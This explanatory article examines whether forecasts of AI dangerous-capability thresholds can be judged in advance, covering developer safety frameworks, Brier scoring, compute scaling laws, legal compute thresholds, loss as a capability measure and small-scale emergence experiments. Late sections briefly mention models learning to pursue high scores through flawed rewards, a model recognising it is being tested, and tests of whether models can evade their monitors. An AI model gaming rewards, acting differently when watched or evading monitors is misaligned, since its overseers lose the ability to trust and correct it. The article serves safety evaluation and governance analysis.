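# Can Predictions That AI Will Reach Dangerous Capability Thresholds Be Checked in Advance?

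## What is being predicted, and what would it mean to check it in advance?

Companies that build large AI models, governments that regulate them and a small community of forecasters all predict what future models will be able to do. Some of these predictions are warnings that a coming model will help someone with little training make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers without human help, or speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. Companies delay releases and legislators draft laws because of such warnings, so they need to know early how good the warnings are. Judging them is straightforward in principle once the outcome is known, but judging them beforehand is harder and more useful.

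Most of these predictions concern a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in documents they call safety frameworks or scaling policies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have one.

### Three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its lower biology threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar threshold, called High, at models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Only Anthropic's threshold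 includes deployment, and only OpenAI's names a baseline year, so a model could cross one without crossing the other.

The clearest definition for cybersecurity is OpenAI's upper level, Critical, which calls for safeguards during a model's development as well as before release. A model reaches this level if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it still applied this definition to a new model that September.

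Anthropic counts its threshold for AI research as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, then grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

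Anthropic's wording lets the company "observe or expect" this doubling. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. So the forecast "Anthropic will declare the threshold met this year" was right, although the declaration was itself based on a prediction, while the forecast "Anthropic will find that a released model meets it" was wrong at that date.

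### Four forms of prediction

A dated prediction has a deadline, for example that some model will meet OpenAI's High threshold in biology by the end of 2027. Checking it only requires waiting until that date and having someone judge whether a model has met the threshold. But whether it comes true depends on everything that could affect the timing, including budgets, chip supply and the law, so a forecaster can understand the science perfectly and still be wrong because a company postponed a training run.

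Compute-conditional predictions state that models trained with more than a certain amount of compute will be able to do a certain thing, without giving a date. Laws that attach duties to a compute figure rely on a loose version of this idea, and *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes such compute thresholds as common in policy despite significant limitations. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, contained a stricter version. Its tests were to leave a sixfold "scaling buffer", which amounts to a claim that a model could grow by about that factor and still fall short of the capability threshold. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its evaluations in one domain were never designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. The company dropped the sixfold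 figure in October 2024. A conditional prediction also goes untested if nobody trains a model that large.

The condition may instead be access. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's September announcement of the new model, concludes that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. This is a fair summary of test results for an existing model. But if a prediction about a future model uses the same phrase and the model fails, the forecaster can always reply that the testers had the wrong tools, or that their elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools or further training) was poor. A prediction that depends on access therefore has to specify the tools.

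Next-model predictions come mostly from developers, about systems they are already building. They resolve soonest, and the people making them know the most, but they are often worded so that no outcome could prove them wrong. In spring 2025, Google wrote in the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which Newman and colleagues quote, that it found it "possible" that revisions over the next few months could reach the company's cybersecurity threshold. That statement would be correct whether or not a revision reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published a few weeks before the Astra announcement, said the company could not "rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level. This described OpenAI's evidence in August and would have been accurate whatever the September assessment found. It was a sensible reason to tighten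 security, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

Actual warnings usually mix these forms without marking the joins, and much of the work of assessing them lies in pulling the forms apart.

### Truth and assessability

Assessability is the extent to which people can judge a prediction's quality before the outcome is known. Quality is different from truth, which only the outcome settles. For example, if someone says a fair die will certainly land on six and it does, the prediction was true but bad. A good prediction would have given six a one-in-six chance, and the forecaster could have defended it before the roll by pointing to the die's shape and the record of earlier rolls.

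Warnings about AI rarely come with probabilities as clear as those of a die, but an assessor can still examine the resolution criteria, the method's record in backtests, the forecaster's calibration, any intermediate predictions that resolve sooner, and the evidence for the claimed mechanism early on.

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a prediction came true. A decent test of them is whether two people who disagree about AI would have to reach the same verdict on an invented result. Anthropic's threshold for AI research failed this test. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic reworded it in April to mean capabilities. In July it revised the text again to address the unsettled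 case in which AI tools make research dramatically faster but other factors slow it down by as much, leaving overall progress level. Anthropic decided that this would not count, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anyone who had made a prediction using the February wording would have seen the threshold change twice in under five months.

Since October 2024 Anthropic has declined to rely on tests specified in advance because, it says, they may miss emerging risks or trigger too early. A safety team that expects surprises has good reason to keep its tests flexible. But that flexibility makes the company's thresholds poorly suited to forecasting, since forecasters have to supply their own rules for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed.

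A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data and compares its output with what happened next. For example, a forecaster could extrapolate test scores using only the results available at the end of 2024, then compare the predictions for 2026 with the actual scores. A method designed in 2026 will pass this test easily if its inventor has already seen those scores. Even a method that predicts benchmark scores well may not predict when AI will enable novices to cause serious harm.

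Intermediate predictions are the claims that a forecaster's reasoning implies for an earlier date. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement through either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and the lagging one is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Someone who expects the lagging indicator in 2028 should be willing to say when the leading one will appear. Google has an early-warning line below its cybersecurity threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed that line by spring 2025. Such early results help decide between rival views only if those views predict different results. If worried and sceptical forecasters both expected Gemini to pass the warning line, the result was not evidence for either side's view of the threshold.

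The remaining thing to check is the mechanism, the causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if someone can identify such a pathway and evaluations can closely track the potential for that harm. For a novice in biology, the pathway has several steps. The model must have the relevant knowledge, it must convey that knowledge to a person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and the person must then do the work by hand with materials they have obtained. Excellent exam scores are evidence of the knowledge but almost no evidence of the other steps. The Astra case has a smaller gap. Expert testers had Astra attack one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and it built working exploit chains for both. OpenAI combined this with benchmark results to conclude that the model met a definition that refers to "many" systems. The conclusion may well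 be correct, but the tests did not cover the step from two systems to many.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Of all the things to which a calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about four in five occur. To measure a record like this, forecasters use proper scoring rules, which grade probabilities in such a way that stating one's real belief gives the best expected grade. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is

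(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast of an event that does not happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A 50% forecast of the same event scores 0.25. Had the event happened, the 80% forecast would have scored 0.04 and the 50% forecast 0.25 again. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 80% but says 100% to sound decisive expects a score of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for saying 80%.

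One outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster, because even a perfectly calibrated person's 80% predictions fail one time in five. Suppose Anna gives 80% to a threshold crossing, Ben gives 50%, and the crossing does not happen. Anna's Brier score is far worse (0.64 against 0.25, where lower is better). But the result had a 20% chance if Anna was right and a 50% chance if Ben was, so it favours Ben by only 2.5 to 1, which is a weak reason to ignore Anna next time. If they instead gave the same two numbers on ten separate questions and eight came out yes, the evidence would favour Anna by about 7 to 1. With fifty questions and forty yeses, it would favour her by about 15,000 to 1.

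Those figures assume that the questions are independent, but predictions about capability thresholds are few and mostly not independent. A single surprise in how models improve can settle half a dozen at once. Calibration alone is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. If half of all questions resolve yes, a person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but gives no information about which questions will resolve yes.

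### Rewording a warning

Take a sentence of a familiar kind: "A larger model could soon help novices make biological weapons." No result would refute it. A version that a judge could resolve might run like this:

> By 31 December 2028, will a randomised trial report that people using an AI model completed a set of harmless laboratory procedures at least twice as often as people with the internet but no AI model? All participants must be adults with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory training. The model must have at least ten times the training compute of any model on sale on 1 January 2027, and its safeguards must be switched off. Three biosecurity specialists with no stake in any developer will choose the procedures beforehand, as stand-ins for the steps in producing a known pathogen, and will rule on the result. If nobody runs such a trial, the question is void.

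A forecaster can now give a probability of 30% and score 0.49 if the answer is yes or 0.09 if it is no. Nearly every rewording has also changed the claim.

The question defines "larger" as ten times the training compute. If a developer reaches the same ability through better algorithms, that won't count, even though the warning was essentially right. The judges will also need a rule for estimating compute, because developers often keep the figure secret.

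"Novices" now means volunteers with science degrees. These volunteers fit Anthropic's definition fairly well, but the warning was about people who want to do harm, who may try for longer than a volunteer would or have worse equipment.

Here, harmless procedures stand in for making biological weapons. Some stand-in is unavoidable because nobody can ethically run the real test, but this one leaves out obtaining dangerous material and deploying it. Anthropic's threshold includes deployment, so a positive result would not show that a model had crossed it. How much the result would show depends on the evidence that success at the harmless procedures predicts success at the real task, which is the mechanism check again.

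The meaning of "help" depends most on the comparison group. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, so it depends on what people without the model can use. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while the question above uses the internet at the time of the trial, without AI models. But the original sentence was about a *larger* model, which suggests that size makes the difference. A trial that only compares people with and without the model can't test that, because a smaller model might have helped just as much. It would need a third group with an older model.

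A rise from 40 successes in a hundred to 80 counts as "at least twice as often", and so does a rise from 5 to 10. But with a hundred people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the second one in roughly one trial in five, so the judges should also set a standard of statistical evidence before they see the data.

The prediction now has a date instead of "soon", but the date is for the published trial rather than the ability itself. A model that could do all this in autumn 2028 might not have a finished trial until the following spring.

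The original sentence also leaves out who decides whether the threshold has been reached. Under the developers' own frameworks, the developer decides. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation that the leadership can accept or reject, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The reworded question gives the decision to outsiders, but they can make it only if a developer lets someone run the trial with the safeguards off. A developer that refuses can leave the question permanently void.

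## How far does training compute predict a dangerous capability?

The reworded question about novices used training compute to define a larger model, and several laws do the same. Compute is appealing for this purpose because developers must decide how much to buy before training starts, and because it has a regular mathematical relation to the loss, one measure of a model's quality. But people worry about a model's skills, and the relation between loss and skills is far less regular.

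### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 there, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Developers average this over text that the model did not see in training. The average falls as training compute grows, along a curve of this form:

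L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the avoidable loss. Better data and algorithms reduce it by lowering a, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found trends of this kind, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, although they left out the floor. Both went on to co-found Anthropic. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a version with a floor:

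L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and training takes about 6ND FLOP. If a developer splits its compute between model size and data to minimize loss, the formula reduces to the simpler one above, with b = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the avoidable loss by about 30%, from about 0.24 at 6×10^23 FLOP to 0.17 at 6×10^24 and 0.12 at 6×10^25.

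The formula has no term for individual skills, and a model can gain one with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on some expertise, and the probability a model gives the correct answer there rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on each of those tokens drops by 4.5, but its average loss drops by only 0.000045, less than a thousandth of the drop from the first tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster could therefore predict the loss curve to three decimal places and still not foresee that the model would gain the expertise.

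### Whether skills appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did so at about 10^23 FLOP. If dangerous skills arrived like this, a safety team could test one model, find none, and have no warning that the next model would have them.

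Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed apparently sudden jumps in ability to the scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities they counted appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, its chance of a wholly correct answer is p^10. As p climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the all-or-nothing score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its score rose gradually instead of jumping. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh metric.

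This makes forecasting easier, but the jumps are still real. An attacker gets nothing from an exploit chain if one of its ten steps fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for harm. Someone who measures the success rate on each step of a dangerous task can see the jump coming, provided they know what the steps are and how errors combine. The p^10 formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected, so a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do much better than the formula predicts.

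Later work also found some thresholds that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that models with equal loss scored about equally well, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with smooth scoring. That value differed between tasks, and the researchers found it by measuring models on both sides of it.

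*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fits curves to about 100 published models instead of training new ones. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few numbers. Within each family of models, those numbers rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. An S-shaped curve then relates them to performance on a harder task. Several supposedly emergent skills followed such a curve, and the method used simpler tests to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools).

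The S-curve is useful only if a test for the target skill already exists and some models have begun to score above the bottom of the curve. Few such measurements exist for a novice's success in a laboratory. The model families also differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, so a compute figure fitted to one developer's models is a poor guide to another's. A developer can get a more precise curve by training its own series of small models.

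### What half an order of magnitude costs

Suppose a forecaster judges that a family of models will cross some capability threshold at 10^26 FLOP, give or take half an order of magnitude. That range runs from about 3.2×10^25 to 3.2×10^26 FLOP, so the compute needed is uncertain by a factor of ten. Even for arithmetic, which is about as easy to test as any skill, the training compute at which performance jumped differed by a factor of five between GPT-3 and LaMDA.

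If every point in the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, one with 10^26 has a 50% chance, and one with 2×10^26 has an 80% chance. These forecasts can be graded with a Brier score, but they give a safety team little assurance when it scales up a model. If a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP turns out to be below the threshold, a model with six times as much compute then has an 87% chance of being above it. So the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have offered little protection if the company had known only the compute.

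The uncertainty is this wide because the curve is so flat. Turning the scaling law round gives the compute needed to reach a given loss:

C = (a / (L − L0))^(1/b)

With b at 0.15, the power 1/b is nearly 7, so small errors in the loss become large errors in the compute. An error of 19% either way in the avoidable loss at which a skill appears produces the tenfold range in compute. For a model with a total loss of 1.86, of which 0.17 is avoidable, that error spans about 0.06, or 3% of the total loss. Nobody has shown that they can predict the loss at which a dangerous skill will appear that accurately.

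The range also covers a good deal of time. If training compute triples each year, as in the earlier example, it takes about two years to grow tenfold. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows tenfold in about one year.

### Legal thresholds as predictions

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Common estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP, so the presumption was roughly right when negotiators settled the text that December. The most advanced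 models have since improved, so a model built today with 2023 methods and 1.5×10^25 FLOP would trigger the presumption despite falling far short of them. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold would be far worse than the extra paperwork from such a false alarm.

The 2023 US executive order on AI came closer to the warnings about novices, because its definition of covered models included those that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department could write technical criteria, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA and proteins. The thousandfold lower threshold for biological models implies that specialised data lets a model reach a dangerous capability with much less compute. EvolutionaryScale's protein model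 ESM3 passed that threshold in 2024 with about 10^24 FLOP. But the reporting rule did not require a test of whether a model met the definition, so ESM3 passing the threshold did little to show whether 10^23 was the right number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU and at least two US states still use compute thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set theirs at 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on figures that Anthropic released in December. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California bill, but since June 2026 it has urged legislators to use 10^25 instead.

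### Compute as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for compute thresholds because training compute correlates with capability, can be measured, is known to developers early and can be verified by outsiders. A regulator can therefore act before a model exists. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They want it to trigger notification and closer testing, but not to determine by itself which safeguards a model needs.

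Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which skills appear at which scale. Critics say that better algorithms, distillation (training on another model's outputs), and reasoning at run time (using extra computation on each question after training) all weaken the relation.

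As algorithms improve, a fixed amount of training compute produces a more capable model, but the rate of improvement is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that pace had held, performance that took 10^26 FLOP when the US order came out in October 2023 would take a little under 4×10^24 FLOP by December 2026. The figure would be 1.5×10^25 FLOP with a fourteen-month halving time and 5×10^23 FLOP with a five-month one.

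McCandlish gave more direct evidence on 4 December 2026, saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. If the 10^26 thresholds in the state laws are meant to pick out the most capable models, this is a large miss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish blamed reliance on that figure for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish also expects the proposed 10^25 threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently. This makes the company's support for a lower threshold somewhat more persuasive.

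The disclosure also bears on Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute. A regulator with legal powers could probably do so, for example from a cloud provider's records. Outsiders without such powers have been guessing, and McCandlish says their guesses for Claude have generally been too high. Laboratories keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and an audit of capability forecasts found only seven systems with both a compute figure and a measured time horizon (the length of task a model can complete). Epoch AI, a research group, combines compute data with benchmark trends to estimate how much progress came from bigger training runs and how much from better software. If its compute figures for recent models are too high, it will attribute too much of the progress to bigger runs.

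Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that compute explains less than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. AP reports that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason.

Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output, also makes training compute a less reliable predictor. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published by Understanding AI in December 2024, noted that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the larger Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks. One reported reason was that Anthropic had trained a bigger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to generate training data for Sonnet instead of releasing it. The EU's AI Act counts the compute a developer spends generating such data, but a developer that learns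 from a competitor's model can't count what the competitor spent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They can distill American models and copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven. So the compute needed for a capability depends partly on whether someone else already has it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. Its base model had taken about 3×10^24 FLOP by common estimates, well under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

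Run-time reasoning is harder to separate from training, since developers use reinforcement learning (further training that rewards successful answers) to teach models to reason well. The compute used for that training can count towards a legal threshold, but the compute used to answer a question doesn't. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from the later stages of training alone. A forecaster who looked only at the size of the base model would have predicted no change. Tools and later improvements can also raise a model's effective compute after its training compute has been counted.

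Heim and Koessler's modest claim that compute is a reasonable first filter mostly holds if legislators set the threshold low and keep adjusting it. The 10^26 FLOP threshold has failed to identify the most capable models. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it set no limits on its own pace, although compute would still matter greatly for experiments and reinforcement learning. Regulators could check this compute-conditional prediction in a year or two if developers had to disclose their compute figures.

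### Measuring the loss instead

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure one step closer to capability than training compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and so reflects both better algorithms and more compute. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki published the perplexity of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code.

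GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could monitor and understand AI well enough to meet some concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

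The claim about 0.68 to 0.70 is a weak forecast. Pachocki says that the capabilities are unknown and that OpenAI may not be testing for them, so there are no criteria for judging whether the claim came true. Past losses were matched to past skills after the results were known, and Pachocki grants that it was not clear beforehand that those skills would appear at those levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, said more bluntly, in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale.

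Predicting when a model will reach a given loss is also hard. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the new pace and about a year and a half at the old one.

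Pachocki also lists the measure's drawbacks: developers use different test data, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and written-out reasoning raises ability a great deal without lowering perplexity. The floor, L0 in the scaling law, is also unknown, and it matters more as models get closer to it. For illustration, if b is 0.15 on OpenAI's data too, going from 0.732 to 0.70 takes a little under three times the effective compute with a floor of 0.5, and a little over six times with a floor of 0.6. The same small step on the chart could therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

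*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. But Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

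| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
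| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed while the index rose by 22 points. A limit on how low loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model can do a lot, but a high loss is poor evidence that it can't, which is what a safety team most wants to establish.

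The 2026 rows fit Pachocki's claim better. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards, the model with the lower loss has the higher index. In the remaining pair, the August internal model scored below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. Loss seems to rank a single developer's models well while that developer is making progress in pretraining, and badly when the gains come from elsewhere. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, sit close together on OpenAI's chart. To predict capability from loss, an assessor would have to know in advance whether the gains would come from pretraining.

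Kaplan also expects that a binding limit on loss would make it a less reliable measure. A developer could make its model's loss look worse, without hurting the finished product, by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training or by letting the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. By contrast, making a model look weak on a broad capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

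A cap might also push developers towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier because a flaw in the rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. The evidence for this comes from Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, in which scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models and because, as Kaplan concedes, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of them to realise it was being tested.

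Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more closely than loss does. But developers can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, while they can measure the index only after reinforcement learning, when they have already built the model it was meant to warn about.

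## Can small training runs show when a capability will appear?

A very small language model can finish training in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Researchers can train dozens of them, forecast when a skill will appear in each one, and learn the same day whether they were right. This lets them run the strictest test available, in which they fix the forecasting rule first and then use it to predict when the skill will appear in new training runs. Howe (2026) ran this test on one skill in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

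### Scoring a warning

A forecasting rule of this kind tracks a signal during training and triggers an alarm when the signal crosses a preset level. Lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the appearance of the skill. A long lead time is weak evidence on its own that a rule works, because a rule that triggers an alarm at the first step of every run would also have one. Testers therefore also need runs in which the skill never appears, so that they can measure the false-alarm rate, the share of those runs that trigger an alarm.

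To test for false alarms, Howe built negative controls, which are runs in which the skill cannot form. In some, the training data gave the model no reason to learn the skill, and in others the network was too shallow to perform it. Cutting an ordinary run short would not be a fair test, because the skill might have appeared soon afterwards and the alarm would have been right.

Freezing a probe before testing it on new runs matters as much as using controls. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. One of Howe's probes gave 34,200 steps of warning of this change in early tests. In fresh runs, it also gave warnings on the controls, and it turned out to have mostly been detecting the experimenter's own changes to the training.

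### Thirty runs of one small model

The main experiment was on induction, the skill of copying a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" appears again, the model should predict "Potter". Language models do this with attention heads, components that look back at earlier tokens. A previous-token head marks each position with the token just before it. An induction head then looks for a position marked "Harry" and copies the token it finds there. The induction head needs the previous-token head's output, so the previous-token head is a precursor of induction, and Howe tracked its strength as the signal.

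Howe trained 30 two-layer models, with identical settings except for the random seed, on an artificial language full of repeated passages. The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm sounded beforehand in all 30. Models with earlier alarms also tended to learn induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed to learn induction.

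That result has to beat what a forecaster could work out before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of updates a model needs before induction heads form:

U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of passages in each update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. Doubling the passage length cuts the number of updates needed by about a third. The formula's predictions correlated with the observed timing at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But the formula gives the same prediction for all 30 of Howe's runs, whose events were spread over 1,750 steps. The alarm narrowed the timing to a window of about 300 steps for each run.

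Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of the window, then tested it on the other 15. All 15 events fell inside the window, against a target of 90%. The sample is small, and windows that caught only 82% of events on average would still catch all 15 about one time in twenty.

The rule was then tested blind twice, with no further changes allowed. The first test used a wider model and less repetition in the data, and 10 of 10 events fell inside the window. The second replaced the artificial language with a new one, and 9 of 10 events fell inside the window. In each test, the alarm did not go off on any of the three controls.

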